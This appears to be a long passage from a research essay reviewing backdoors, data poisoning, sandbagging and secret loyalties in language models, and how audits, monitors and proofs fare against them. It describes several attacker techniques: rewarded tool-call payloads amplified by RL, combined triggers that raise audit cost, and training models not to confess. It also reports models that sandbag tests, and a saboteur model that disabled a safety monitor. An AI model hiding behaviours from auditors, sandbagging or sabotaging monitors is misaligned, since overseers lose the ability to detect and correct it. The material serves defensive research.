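Later reinforcement learning can strengthen an implanted behavior if the attacker chooses one that earns reward. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to call an outside tool that the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the models called the tool in at most 0.2% of tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they called it in 40% to 98% of tests on tasks like those in training, and in 13% to 30% on a separate evaluation.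 The attacker did not alter the reinforcement learning data, the reward or the training method.

The tool always gave the right answer, so attempts that called it scored higher than attempts in which the model solved the task alone. Each successful call makes the next one more likely, so even rare calls are enough for the behavior to spread. If a model kept calling the tool at an initial rate of 0.2%, it would do so about 64 times in a training run of 32,000 attempts, which is about the number Hu and colleagues used. The attack requires a training environment that lets the model reach the attacker's tool, and a developer could block that access.

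The attacker can also use the tool to influence the model during reinforcement learning. Zhang found that the tool's answers could instill biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained after deployment even when the model did not call the tool. Blocking the tool after training would therefore not undo all the harm.

Zhang also tested whether existing tools could detect the attack. Models that screen text for unsafe content did not flag it, and language models acting as auditors reached a precision of only 4.5%, even after repeated improvements to their instructions. That means about 21 false alarms for every correct one. The figure depends partly on how rare the attack is among the cases the auditors examine, and it doesn't measure how many attacks they miss. Zhang recommends monitoring the model's behavior during and after reinforcement learning, since a model that looked clean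 beforehand may not stay clean.

### What could explain the conflict

| Experiment | Implanted behavior | Later clean training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, path trigger | Runs the attacker's script | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 92.0% (Pass@32) | 92.7% (Pass@32) |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | Favors a company, without a trigger | Supervised fine-tuning | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |
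| Sanderson and colleagues | Complies with harmful requests | Preference training | Over 90% | Near zero |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, unprepared | Uploads credentials | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 20% |
| Zhang | Calls the attacker's tool | Reinforcement learning | 0–0.2% | 40–98% |

How directly the later training contradicts the implanted behavior best explains whether that behavior survives. Hu and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues took their preference data from the same public collection of harmless and harmful answers. Training on it erased the backdoor for harmful requests but left the backdoor for terminal commands almost untouched. This training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which has little to do with terminal commands. The same pattern appears in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, where compliance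 with harmful requests was the only one of four behaviors that did not last. *Sleeper Agents* also fits, because much of its safety training rewarded good conduct in conversation, while the backdoor affected code.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the reward. Clean reinforcement learning removed the harmful-request backdoor when the reward model preferred refusals. When the reward depended only on finishing the task, it did not remove the agent backdoors, and it amplified the payload that helped the model finish. An attacker who can guess what a developer will reward can design a payload that earns that reward, and guessing is not difficult for programming or mathematics.

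The effect of clean examples also depends on when the model sees them. Zhan and colleagues implanted a backdoor, then weakened it by fine-tuning the model on clean programming work. But Clarke and colleagues found that mixing clean examples in with the poisoned ones can strengthen a backdoor.

The role of the trigger is less certain. The preference for a company that Graf and colleagues implanted had no trigger, so any conversation in clean fine-tuning data could affect it, whereas data that never contains a backdoor's trigger mostly leaves the backdoor intact. However, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* used the same pairs of companies and found that the preference did survive post-training. The results may differ because of the fine-tuning data or the way the preference was measured, but nobody has tested this.

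Model size alone can't explain the disagreement, because the two studies found opposite trends in models of overlapping sizes. One guess is that larger models are better both at keeping a rare rule separate from other behavior and at learning new general habits from fine-tuning, which would preserve backdoors but erase general preferences. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. They also note that many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on poisoning is unknown.

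Premise 3 therefore holds much better for some attackers than for others. An insider who edits the final weights, or a publisher whose customers use a model as it is, faces no later training until the next update. A publisher whose customers fine-tune the model can prepare for the fine-tuning. An outsider has to write text whose effects survive training stages the outsider can't see. For a payload as specific as a terminal command, only a dose of about 500,000 documents, with a trigger that suits the task, has worked reliably so far.

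## Why testing cannot show that a behavior is absent

Premise 4 is that testing cannot show, at a bearable price, that a model has no hidden behavior. Part of the case for it is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of the requests it receives, and an auditor tests it on *n* independent requests drawn at random from the same source. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To rule out a failure rate above *p* with confidence 1 − *δ*, the auditor needs that chance to be no more than *δ*, which gives

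*n* ≈ ln(1/*δ*) / *p*

For 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and ln(1/*δ*) is about 3, so ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. At an assumed 1 cent per test, that costs $30,000. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the number of tests to only 6.9 million, but ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion at 95% confidence takes about three billion tests and costs $30 million. If the grader notices only half of the failures, these test counts and costs double.

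Developers rarely test on this scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures daily. A large company could still afford the three million tests, and a clean result would be good evidence about accidental faults in ordinary use.

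### Triggers that the tests never include

The bound applies only to the kind of requests the auditor samples. Take the coding assistant that omits a login check for Halden Bank. If one real request in ten million names the bank, there is a 74% chance that three million random requests never mention it. If auditors write the tests instead of sampling real requests, the name may never come up, however many tests they write.

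An attacker who plans to type in the trigger personally can choose a string that nobody else would write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. The auditor could use fewer prompts by packing thousands of strings into each one, if the backdoor still works when the trigger is surrounded by random text. But the model would still have to read about 10¹⁵ tokens, which would cost about $1 billion at an assumed $1 per million tokens. Adding a fourth token takes the attacker almost no effort but raises the auditor's cost to $100 trillion. The price of computing would have to fall 100,000-fold to bring that back down to $1 billion.

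A trigger is much easier to find when it has to occur without the attacker's help, like the file path containing "anthropic" that Hu and colleagues used. An auditor could list 100,000 organizations and make 50 requests about each, which would take five million tests and cost $50,000. The attacker can respond by combining conditions. If the backdoor also requires one of 100 kinds of task and one of ten time periods, testing every combination costs $50 million.

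These counts assume that the auditor can only guess the trigger and that a close guess reveals nothing, but neither is always true. An auditor who has the weights can use them to guide the search, and some backdoors respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, as several of the poisoned classifiers described earlier did.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in testing. Every request has some probability of producing the bad behavior, which they call the elicitation probability. An auditor can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request, or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad answer. Even if no test fails, some requests come closer to failure than others, and the auditor can use these near failures to help predict what would happen with many more requests.

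The method converts each elicitation probability *P* into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *P*)

For many distributions, the score that only one request in *n* exceeds rises linearly with ln *n*. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*. If one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%, the line predicts about 0.6% for the worst request in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

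To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts of this kind, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method also worked when they varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

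However, the method assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores lie on the same line as the rarer ones. A sharp trigger breaks both assumptions. A well-made backdoor barely changes the model's answers when the trigger is absent. Adding the trigger raises the payload's probability from near zero to near one in a single step, which an auditor cannot predict from the riskiest ordinary requests. For example, an auditor who tested Mada's models only on code from outside the Linux kernel would have no rising line to extend.

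Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what happens when the kind of request changes, and that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. They also did not test their method against a secret loyalty that slightly biases many answers. It might do better in that case, because the most biased answers in a test would then be informative about rarer ones.

### Anderson's argument from software bugs

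Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson imagined an operating system with a million bugs, each turning up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, an attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, who defends the system with a government's resources, has 10 million hours of testing a year. To stop Paddy, Brian has to find the same bug Paddy found.

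Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in a year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but those results would require 100 million hours of testing. In the ten million hours of Anderson's example, Brian would find about 10,000 bugs and have a 1% chance of having found Paddy's, which makes the argument stronger. By the same calculation as the three million tests above, Brian needs about three billion hours for a 95% chance of finding one particular bug, which is three million times as long as Paddy needs to find any bug.

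Anderson considers three ways out for the defender:

- Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy then needs 100 times as many hours, which is still far fewer than Brian needs.
- A single fix, such as a new compiler, might remove a large share of the security bugs at once.
- Designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, although Anderson doubts that the market would reward them for it.

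The argument applies best to jailbreaks, which are requests that get around a model's safety training. Like bugs, jailbreaks are numerous and exist without anyone planting them, and an attacker needs only one. A backdoor gives the attacker an even greater advantage in one respect, because whoever chose the trigger doesn't have to search for it. But a model may contain only one backdoor, in which case removing it solves the problem, whereas Paddy can move on to another bug when one is fixed.

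Of the solutions Anderson describes, the single fix has the closest counterpart in language models. Further training can remove a backdoor that nobody has found, as clean preference training removed the backdoor for harmful requests. Nobody knows how to confine a language model's critical behavior to a part small enough to check. But a company can use the software around the model to limit what the model can do, and that software can be small enough to check.

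### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that for some models no practical test, however clever, can detect a hidden behavior, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The firm secretly keeps a key that lets it flip the decision on any loan application by slightly altering the application. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the firm's model from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if efficient algorithms fail when they can only submit inputs and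 see the outputs, and white-box undetectable if they fail even with all the weights and training data.

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The firm adds a small circuit to the model that treats part of each application as a message and its signature, and flips the decision if the signature is valid. Finding such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature, so no efficient search can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even if the searcher can read the weights. Collecting old triggers doesn't help, because they don't reveal how to sign a new message.

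This works for any classifier, as long as one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). The attacker must be able to change the finished model. Further training might not help the bank, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that ordinary training leaves its weights unchanged.

Premise 4 is therefore a theorem if the auditor can only test the model, but inspecting the model may still reveal the backdoor. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) point out in their MIT lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML Models*, that an auditor with the weights could see the circuit that checks signatures. If the bank knew which part of the application held the signature, it could also overwrite that part with random values and disable the backdoor without finding a trigger.

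Goldwasser and colleagues use a much simpler network, with one hidden layer, to hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights. The first layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the output layer. The firm trains honestly on the bank's data but draws the random weights from a rigged distribution that clusters them in thin, evenly spaced slices along a secret direction. Adding the secret to an application then flips the decision. No efficient algorithm can tell the rigged weights from ordinary random ones, as long as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

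In this construction the attacker controls only the random numbers. Even a proof that the firm ran the right training program on the right data would not expose the backdoor, unless it also covered where those numbers came from. But anyone who sees an altered application next to the original can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor could survive further training.

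### Backdoors hidden from unlimited computing

An auditor with unlimited computing power could find the backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that even such an auditor could not reliably detect from the full set of weights. The paper calls a backdoor statistically undetectable if the total variation distance between the distributions of backdoored and honest models approaches zero as the network grows. This distance is the largest gap that any test, however slow, can achieve between the rates at which it flags backdoored and honest models.

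Their networks begin with a random matrix *A* that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. The attacker first picks a secret list *z* of *n* entries, each +1 or −1, and then draws each row of *A* at random under the condition that its product with *z* is almost zero. For any input *x*,

*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*

so adding *z* changes the input a great deal and the output hardly at all. This leaves very little trace because an honest random matrix of the same shape almost certainly has many such lists too. The attacker's advantage is in knowing one of them.

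Finding such a list without having planted it is infeasible if learning with errors, a standard lattice problem, is hard. The undetectability does not depend on that assumption. In a small trial with 100 inputs compressed to 30 numbers, the planted list gave an output of length 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best list three search algorithms found gave an output of length 0.13.

The proof covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random and stay frozen during training. The later layers must not stretch or shrink the differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightness values. The attacker controls only how the first layer is drawn, and the rest of the training is done honestly. Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition, because training changes their first layer.

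The attacker also gains less than from most backdoors, because the key produces pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. Such pairs could fool a system that compares images, for example, but they wouldn't make an agent run a command the attacker chose.

The backdoor isn't perfectly hidden, either. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test based on the total size of the matrix's entries beats guessing by about √(*m*/*n*), and that no test can do much better. Ignoring constant factors, the first layer would have to compress its input 10,000-fold to reduce that advantage to 1%. Their demonstration on pictures of clothing compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.57. At that size, the theorem provides little assurance that the backdoor is hidden, and the researchers leave the exact figure to future work.

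### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

To certify a model, an auditor has to rule out bad behavior on every possible input. A monitor that runs while the model is in use only has to judge the input that has just arrived. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function and a distribution of inputs.
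2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the honest function on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the whole function, including its weights if it is a network. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can win this game with high probability. The attacker may change the function in any way but cannot choose the trigger. If the attacker could choose it, they could make the honest and altered functions interchangeable, and no defense would work.

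With unlimited computing power, the defender wins reliably if *ε* is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The defender takes small random samples of the function's answers on ordinary inputs, uses each sample to predict the answer to the suspicious input, and takes the most common prediction. Because the altered answers are so rare, most samples contain none of them. If the most common prediction differs from the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger.

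The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows at least as fast as its number of weights, so for a model with 10 billion weights, the defense's guarantee covers only backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in 10 billion. A backdoor triggered by three random tokens would be rare enough. The obstacle is that the defense can take exponentially long to run.

Christiano and colleagues then show that an efficient defender can protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are even easier to protect. Each question halves the share of random inputs that continue, so only about one in a million reaches an answer 20 questions deep. A rare exception must therefore be on a deep branch, and the defender only has to count the questions the suspicious input went through, which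 takes no longer than running the tree once.

But no efficient defense exists for general circuits of reasonable size if one-way functions and a tool called indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs behave identically, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. The attacker can use it to hide the altered answer so well that even someone looking at the trigger cannot recognize it as the trigger. It is an open question whether the networks that ordinary training produces are more like decision trees or obfuscated circuits.

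The random trigger is the least realistic part of the game, since real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for models that learn to behave well only when they seem to be in training, and they note that the trigger isn't random in that case either. A monitor also has to run on every request, so the work it requires grows with use, while an audit is done for each version of the model.

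### What an attacker gains by poisoning data alone

| Result | What the proof rules out | Assumption | Networks | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | An efficient search that finds a trigger | One-way functions | Any classifier | The finished model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | An efficient inspection of the weights that reveals the backdoor | Hard lattice problems | One hidden layer, with random first-layer weights | Random numbers in training |
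| Bogdanov and colleagues | Any inspection that reliably reveals the backdoor | None for hiding it, hard lattice problems for keeping others from using it | Deep, with a frozen random first layer | Random numbers in the first layer |
| Christiano and colleagues | An efficient monitor that recognizes the trigger | One-way functions and obfuscation | General circuits | The whole function, but not the trigger |

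In every row, the attacker controls something that someone who only writes poisoned text can't. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoned data would leave statistical traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more specific limit on what an attacker who only poisons data can hide.

The proof concerns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. An attacker who poisons data teaches this rule through examples, some with the trigger and payload and some without. Training then produces a model that applies the rule to new inputs, so training is a way of learning the rule from examples. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same process and recover the rule. If no efficient process can learn the rule, the attacker can't implant it by poisoning. A secret key makes no difference, because it can affect the model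 only through the examples.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with the same number of examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Attackers and defenders both stayed at about 50% accuracy on the hard rule, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorized most of their training examples without learning the rule.

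This helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, but an auditor facing 10¹⁵ possible strings has none. Kaneko states that the result covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. A defender could get examples from the logs of a discovered attack, or from the poisoned data if the defender has it. When Kaneko instead used a trigger-search tool to propose likely triggers and had the backdoored model label them, defenders could recover rules that required up to eight strings to appear together. Most attempts failed when the rule required ten.

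Some ways of poisoning may also fall outside the proof, which requires the rule to enter training only through labels. Lamerton and Roger mention subliminal learning and backdoors that emerge from individually harmless training examples. Hu and colleagues wrote documents that stated their rule in prose instead of demonstrating it, so these don't obviously meet that requirement either, though anyone who found the documents could read the rule. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that hides a rule cryptographically by a route outside the proof.

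An insider who can edit the weights has more options than an outsider who can only poison data. According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, so that even an auditor with those weights could not bring out the hidden behavior. The outsider has to rely on the auditor not knowing where to look, so any hint about the target helps the auditor greatly. For example, a list of 100,000 organizations is ten billion times shorter than a list of every three-token string.

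## What behavioral audits find and what they cost

Auditors do more than guess triggers, where the odds of success seem hopeless. They also question the model, put it in invented situations and follow up on anything odd. Researchers measure how well this works with auditing games, in which one team tries to find a behavior that another team has hidden in a test model.

### Human auditors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced blind auditing games for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four teams audited a model that exploited flaws in reward models and had learned to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger report that simply asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. When Anthropic later gave AI agents the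 same task, they depended on tools that read the model's internal activity and on a search engine for its training data. An outside auditor who can only talk to a model has neither, so the teams' success is weak evidence that purely behavioral audits work.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which the auditors did much worse. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. One sandbagged on many kinds of test, while the other did so only on hacking challenges and had as its password an unusual indentation in the list of available tools. The other three models were harmless, but two had distracting habits, such as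 switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

The sandbaggers were reverse backdoors, with bad behavior that was on by default and switched off by a trigger. The auditors could therefore see the bad behavior in ordinary tests, which should have made their job easier than finding a true backdoor. They spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but judged only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and concluded that one of the two sandbaggers was the only model fit for release.

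With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors raised their score to two out of five. Fine-tuning a sandbagger on a single correct answer from a test restored its full ability on that test. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Removing the behavior was easier than proving it had been there. The auditors also ran out of time, and a later analysis suggested that more training would probably have corrected two more verdicts.

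The game took a total of 48 person-hours per model, which would cost $4,800 at an assumed $100 an hour. The verdicts were less accurate than random guessing, though Taylor and colleagues caution that results from one team and so few models can't establish error rates.

### AI agents as auditors

Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing and described three of them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). One agent writes tests for a behavior that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it.

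The second agent investigates a model without knowing what to look for. It won the Marks game in only 13% of runs, partly because it fixated on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Even the higher rate may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used this game while developing it. The two agents were tested on different models and tasks, but the gap between their scores is what one would expect if confirming a suspected behavior is much easier than finding an unknown one.

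The third agent holds hundreds of conversations at once. It brought out 7 of 10 implanted behaviors, but a person still had to read the many suspicious-looking transcripts it produced. Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source tool that expands short instructions into long conversations with a model and has another model score the results.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of test models. They implanted 14 hidden behaviors in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, making four versions of the model for each behavior, or 56 models in total. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in a particular context. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another leans toward Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

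Half of the models learned their behavior from chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to the behavior. They trained half of the models only on example answers that did not reveal it, and the other half with a stricter method that also penalized confessions.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

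| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat plus text completion, one input at a time | About 35% |
| Chat plus starting the model's answers for it, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Chat plus having the model write the user's messages, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Chat plus text completion, in bulk | 58.0% |

In text completion, the agent drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text, which can reveal information it has learned to hide as an assistant. This helped only when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, ran them and returned the results. Left to itself, the agent did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but never matched the best tools in the table.

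How a model had learned its behavior mattered at least as much as the tools. With text completion in bulk, the agent succeeded on 87% and 83% of runs for the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded on only about 31% of runs for models trained on demonstrations. The hardest group to audit had learned from demonstrations and then received the stricter training against confession. For that group, nine of the twelve extra tools made the agent do worse than it did with plain chat, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

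A publisher or an insider who fine-tunes a model can make it harder to audit by training it on demonstrations, but an outsider who poisons web text may not have that choice. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, prose that stated the rule implanted a command-line backdoor far more reliably than imitation transcripts did. If models that learn a backdoor from such prose also reveal it more readily, outside poisoning would be easier to find than AuditBench's average suggests. Nobody has tested this with a backdoor from pretraining.

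The model that favored Anthropic's researchers is the closest thing in AuditBench to a backdoor with a narrow trigger. The agent rarely found the behavior through plain chat. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages revealed the trigger, so the agent didn't have to guess it. The agent then found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the 14 behaviors in AuditBench is triggered by a meaningless string, so it is unclear whether the tool would reveal that kind of trigger too.

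At other times the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. A stronger agent would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the success rates are a better guide to what a small model could do than to what the best current models can do.

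### The price of one run and of one test model

Sheshadri and colleagues give no prices, so any comparison depends on assumptions. If, as before, writing costs $10 per million tokens and reading costs $1 per million, the agent's 25,000 tokens of writing cost 25 cents. Reading costs more, because the agent rereads the conversation at every step. If it takes 50 steps and the conversation averages 50,000 tokens, the agent reads 2.5 million tokens, which costs $2.50. One run therefore costs about $3, plus a small amount for running the model under investigation.

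To make one test model, the researchers generated either 6,000 transcripts or 40,000 documents. At 2,000 tokens per transcript and 1,000 per document, the transcripts would cost $120 and the documents $400. Fine-tuning might add $10 to $50 for rented processors, and training the model not to confess would cost extra. An auditor could therefore pay for at least 50 audit runs with the money needed to create one hidden behavior.

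On these figures, auditing costs less than corrupting training, which goes against premise 4. But attackers don't need to spend as much as these researchers did. Mada's Linux backdoor cost about $30 to implant, which would pay for only ten audit runs. Unlike the attacker, who knows when the job is done, the auditor also has to decide how many failed runs are enough.

### Why repetition does not buy certainty

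If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, seven runs would find the behavior 95% of the time, because 1 − 0.645⁷ is about 0.95. That would cost about $20. The calculation fails because the average hides large differences between behaviors. If a run succeeds with probability *p*, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Hidden behavior | Successful runs with plain chat | Runs needed for 95% |
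|---|---|---|
| Protects animals by withholding information | 60 of 64 | 2 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 10 |
| Opposes AI regulation (one version of the model) | 1 of 16 | 47 |

The last figure is very rough because it depends on a single success. If the agent can't find a behavior at all, no number of runs would be enough, and an auditor whose runs keep finding nothing can't tell whether the agent's inability is the reason.

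A run counts as successful if the right answer is among its ten guesses, but the agent can't identify which one is right. After 47 runs, the auditor has up to 470 guesses to check. Checking one guess takes little work, but some wrong guesses will look right because Llama has its own quirks that the researchers did not remove.

Changing the method helps more than repeating it. On the model that opposed AI regulation, the success rate rose from 1 of 16 runs to 15 of 16 when the agent could use text completion in bulk. With Petri's summaries, the agent did slightly worse overall than with plain chat. It found the model that agrees with mistaken users more often (41 of 64 runs instead of 17) but the model that protects animals less often (37 runs instead of 60). The summaries drew the agent's attention to what Petri's standard instructions covered, and it explored less on its own. An auditor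 with a fixed budget should therefore combine several methods rather than run the best one many times, although all of them could still miss the same behavior.

### Clean verdicts and false alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would flag a clean model. Without that false-alarm rate, an auditor can't tell how far to trust a clean result. If the auditor starts from a 5% chance of a hidden behavior, as in the earlier example, and the audit catches 58% of hidden behaviors and never flags a clean model, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 2.2%.

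Suppose the audit also flags 40% of clean models. A clean result then lowers the estimate only to about 3.6%, and a flagged model is still 93% likely to be clean. The 40% is invented but not unreasonably high, since the auditors in the sandbagging game wrongly flagged all three harmless models at first and still suspected two of them at the end.

A developer could accept false alarms if investigating them took little work. In that game, 48 hours of work per model did not settle whether the alarms were false. A developer with an unresolved alarm would have to delay the release, retrain the model at great expense or release a model it still suspects.

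### Searching for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor's prior knowledge helps. They audited models of three sizes that had the narrow loyalties to one politician described earlier. Their five black-box techniques ranged from asking the model about its loyalty to letting it write both sides of a conversation. At each level of knowledge, they collected 150 answers from each model and checked every apparent detection by hand.

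| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| When this loyalty activates | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whom the model is loyal to | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

With no detections in 150 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Surprisingly, knowing when the loyalty activates did not help at all. This may be partly because the scoring counted an admission only if it named the politician, which is much easier for a model to do when the question already contains the name.

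These rates are per answer, so an auditor who knew the name and asked many questions would probably see the loyalty eventually. At 3.3% per answer, 90 independent answers would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the auditor would also have to recognize it as real, since models under pressure often describe secret loyalties that nobody gave them. Lamerton and Roger checked the 106 answers that an automated judge flagged across all the tests and confirmed only 71.

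They also used Petri, running 20 conversations per model at each level of knowledge. Petri's scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from the originals until they gave it both the politician and the activation condition. It then brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations because it often went along with extreme requests.

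The auditor therefore needs to compare results for different names. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model with other politicians' names, the model appeared loyal in 4% to 8% of answers, compared with 18% for the true principal. This difference is good evidence of a specific loyalty if the auditor already knows which name to try.

Petri sometimes missed the loyalty even when it was given both the politician and the condition. Lamerton and Roger made three more models with a smaller share of poisoned data, and these showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of new conversations written to trigger it. Petri brought it out in only 3 of 60 conversations, all three with the same model, so the other two models would have passed the audit.

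An auditor could test every plausible principal in turn. Suppose the auditor tries each of the 25 high-priority principals in Banerjee's essay under 100 possible activation conditions, with 20 conversations per combination. That comes to 50,000 conversations, or $50,000 at an assumed $1 each. Testing 2,000 principals the same way would cost $4 million. Lamerton and Roger call such a search computationally prohibitive for even a moderately broad list. It would be for a small research group, but a leading AI company could afford to test the shorter list and perhaps the longer one. The greater difficulty is that the auditor could test the right combination in all 20 conversations and still find nothing.

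These models are small and have a single kind of loyalty, which did not always appear when it should have. A better-made loyalty might appear more reliably and so be easier to trigger in an audit.

### Audits before a release

The leading companies' models matter most, and Anthropic has tested its procedure for auditing its own. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. In one transcript, a saboteur that was supposed to repair a safety monitor disabled it instead. The researchers added two harmless versions and ran a lighter form of Anthropic's pre-release audit.

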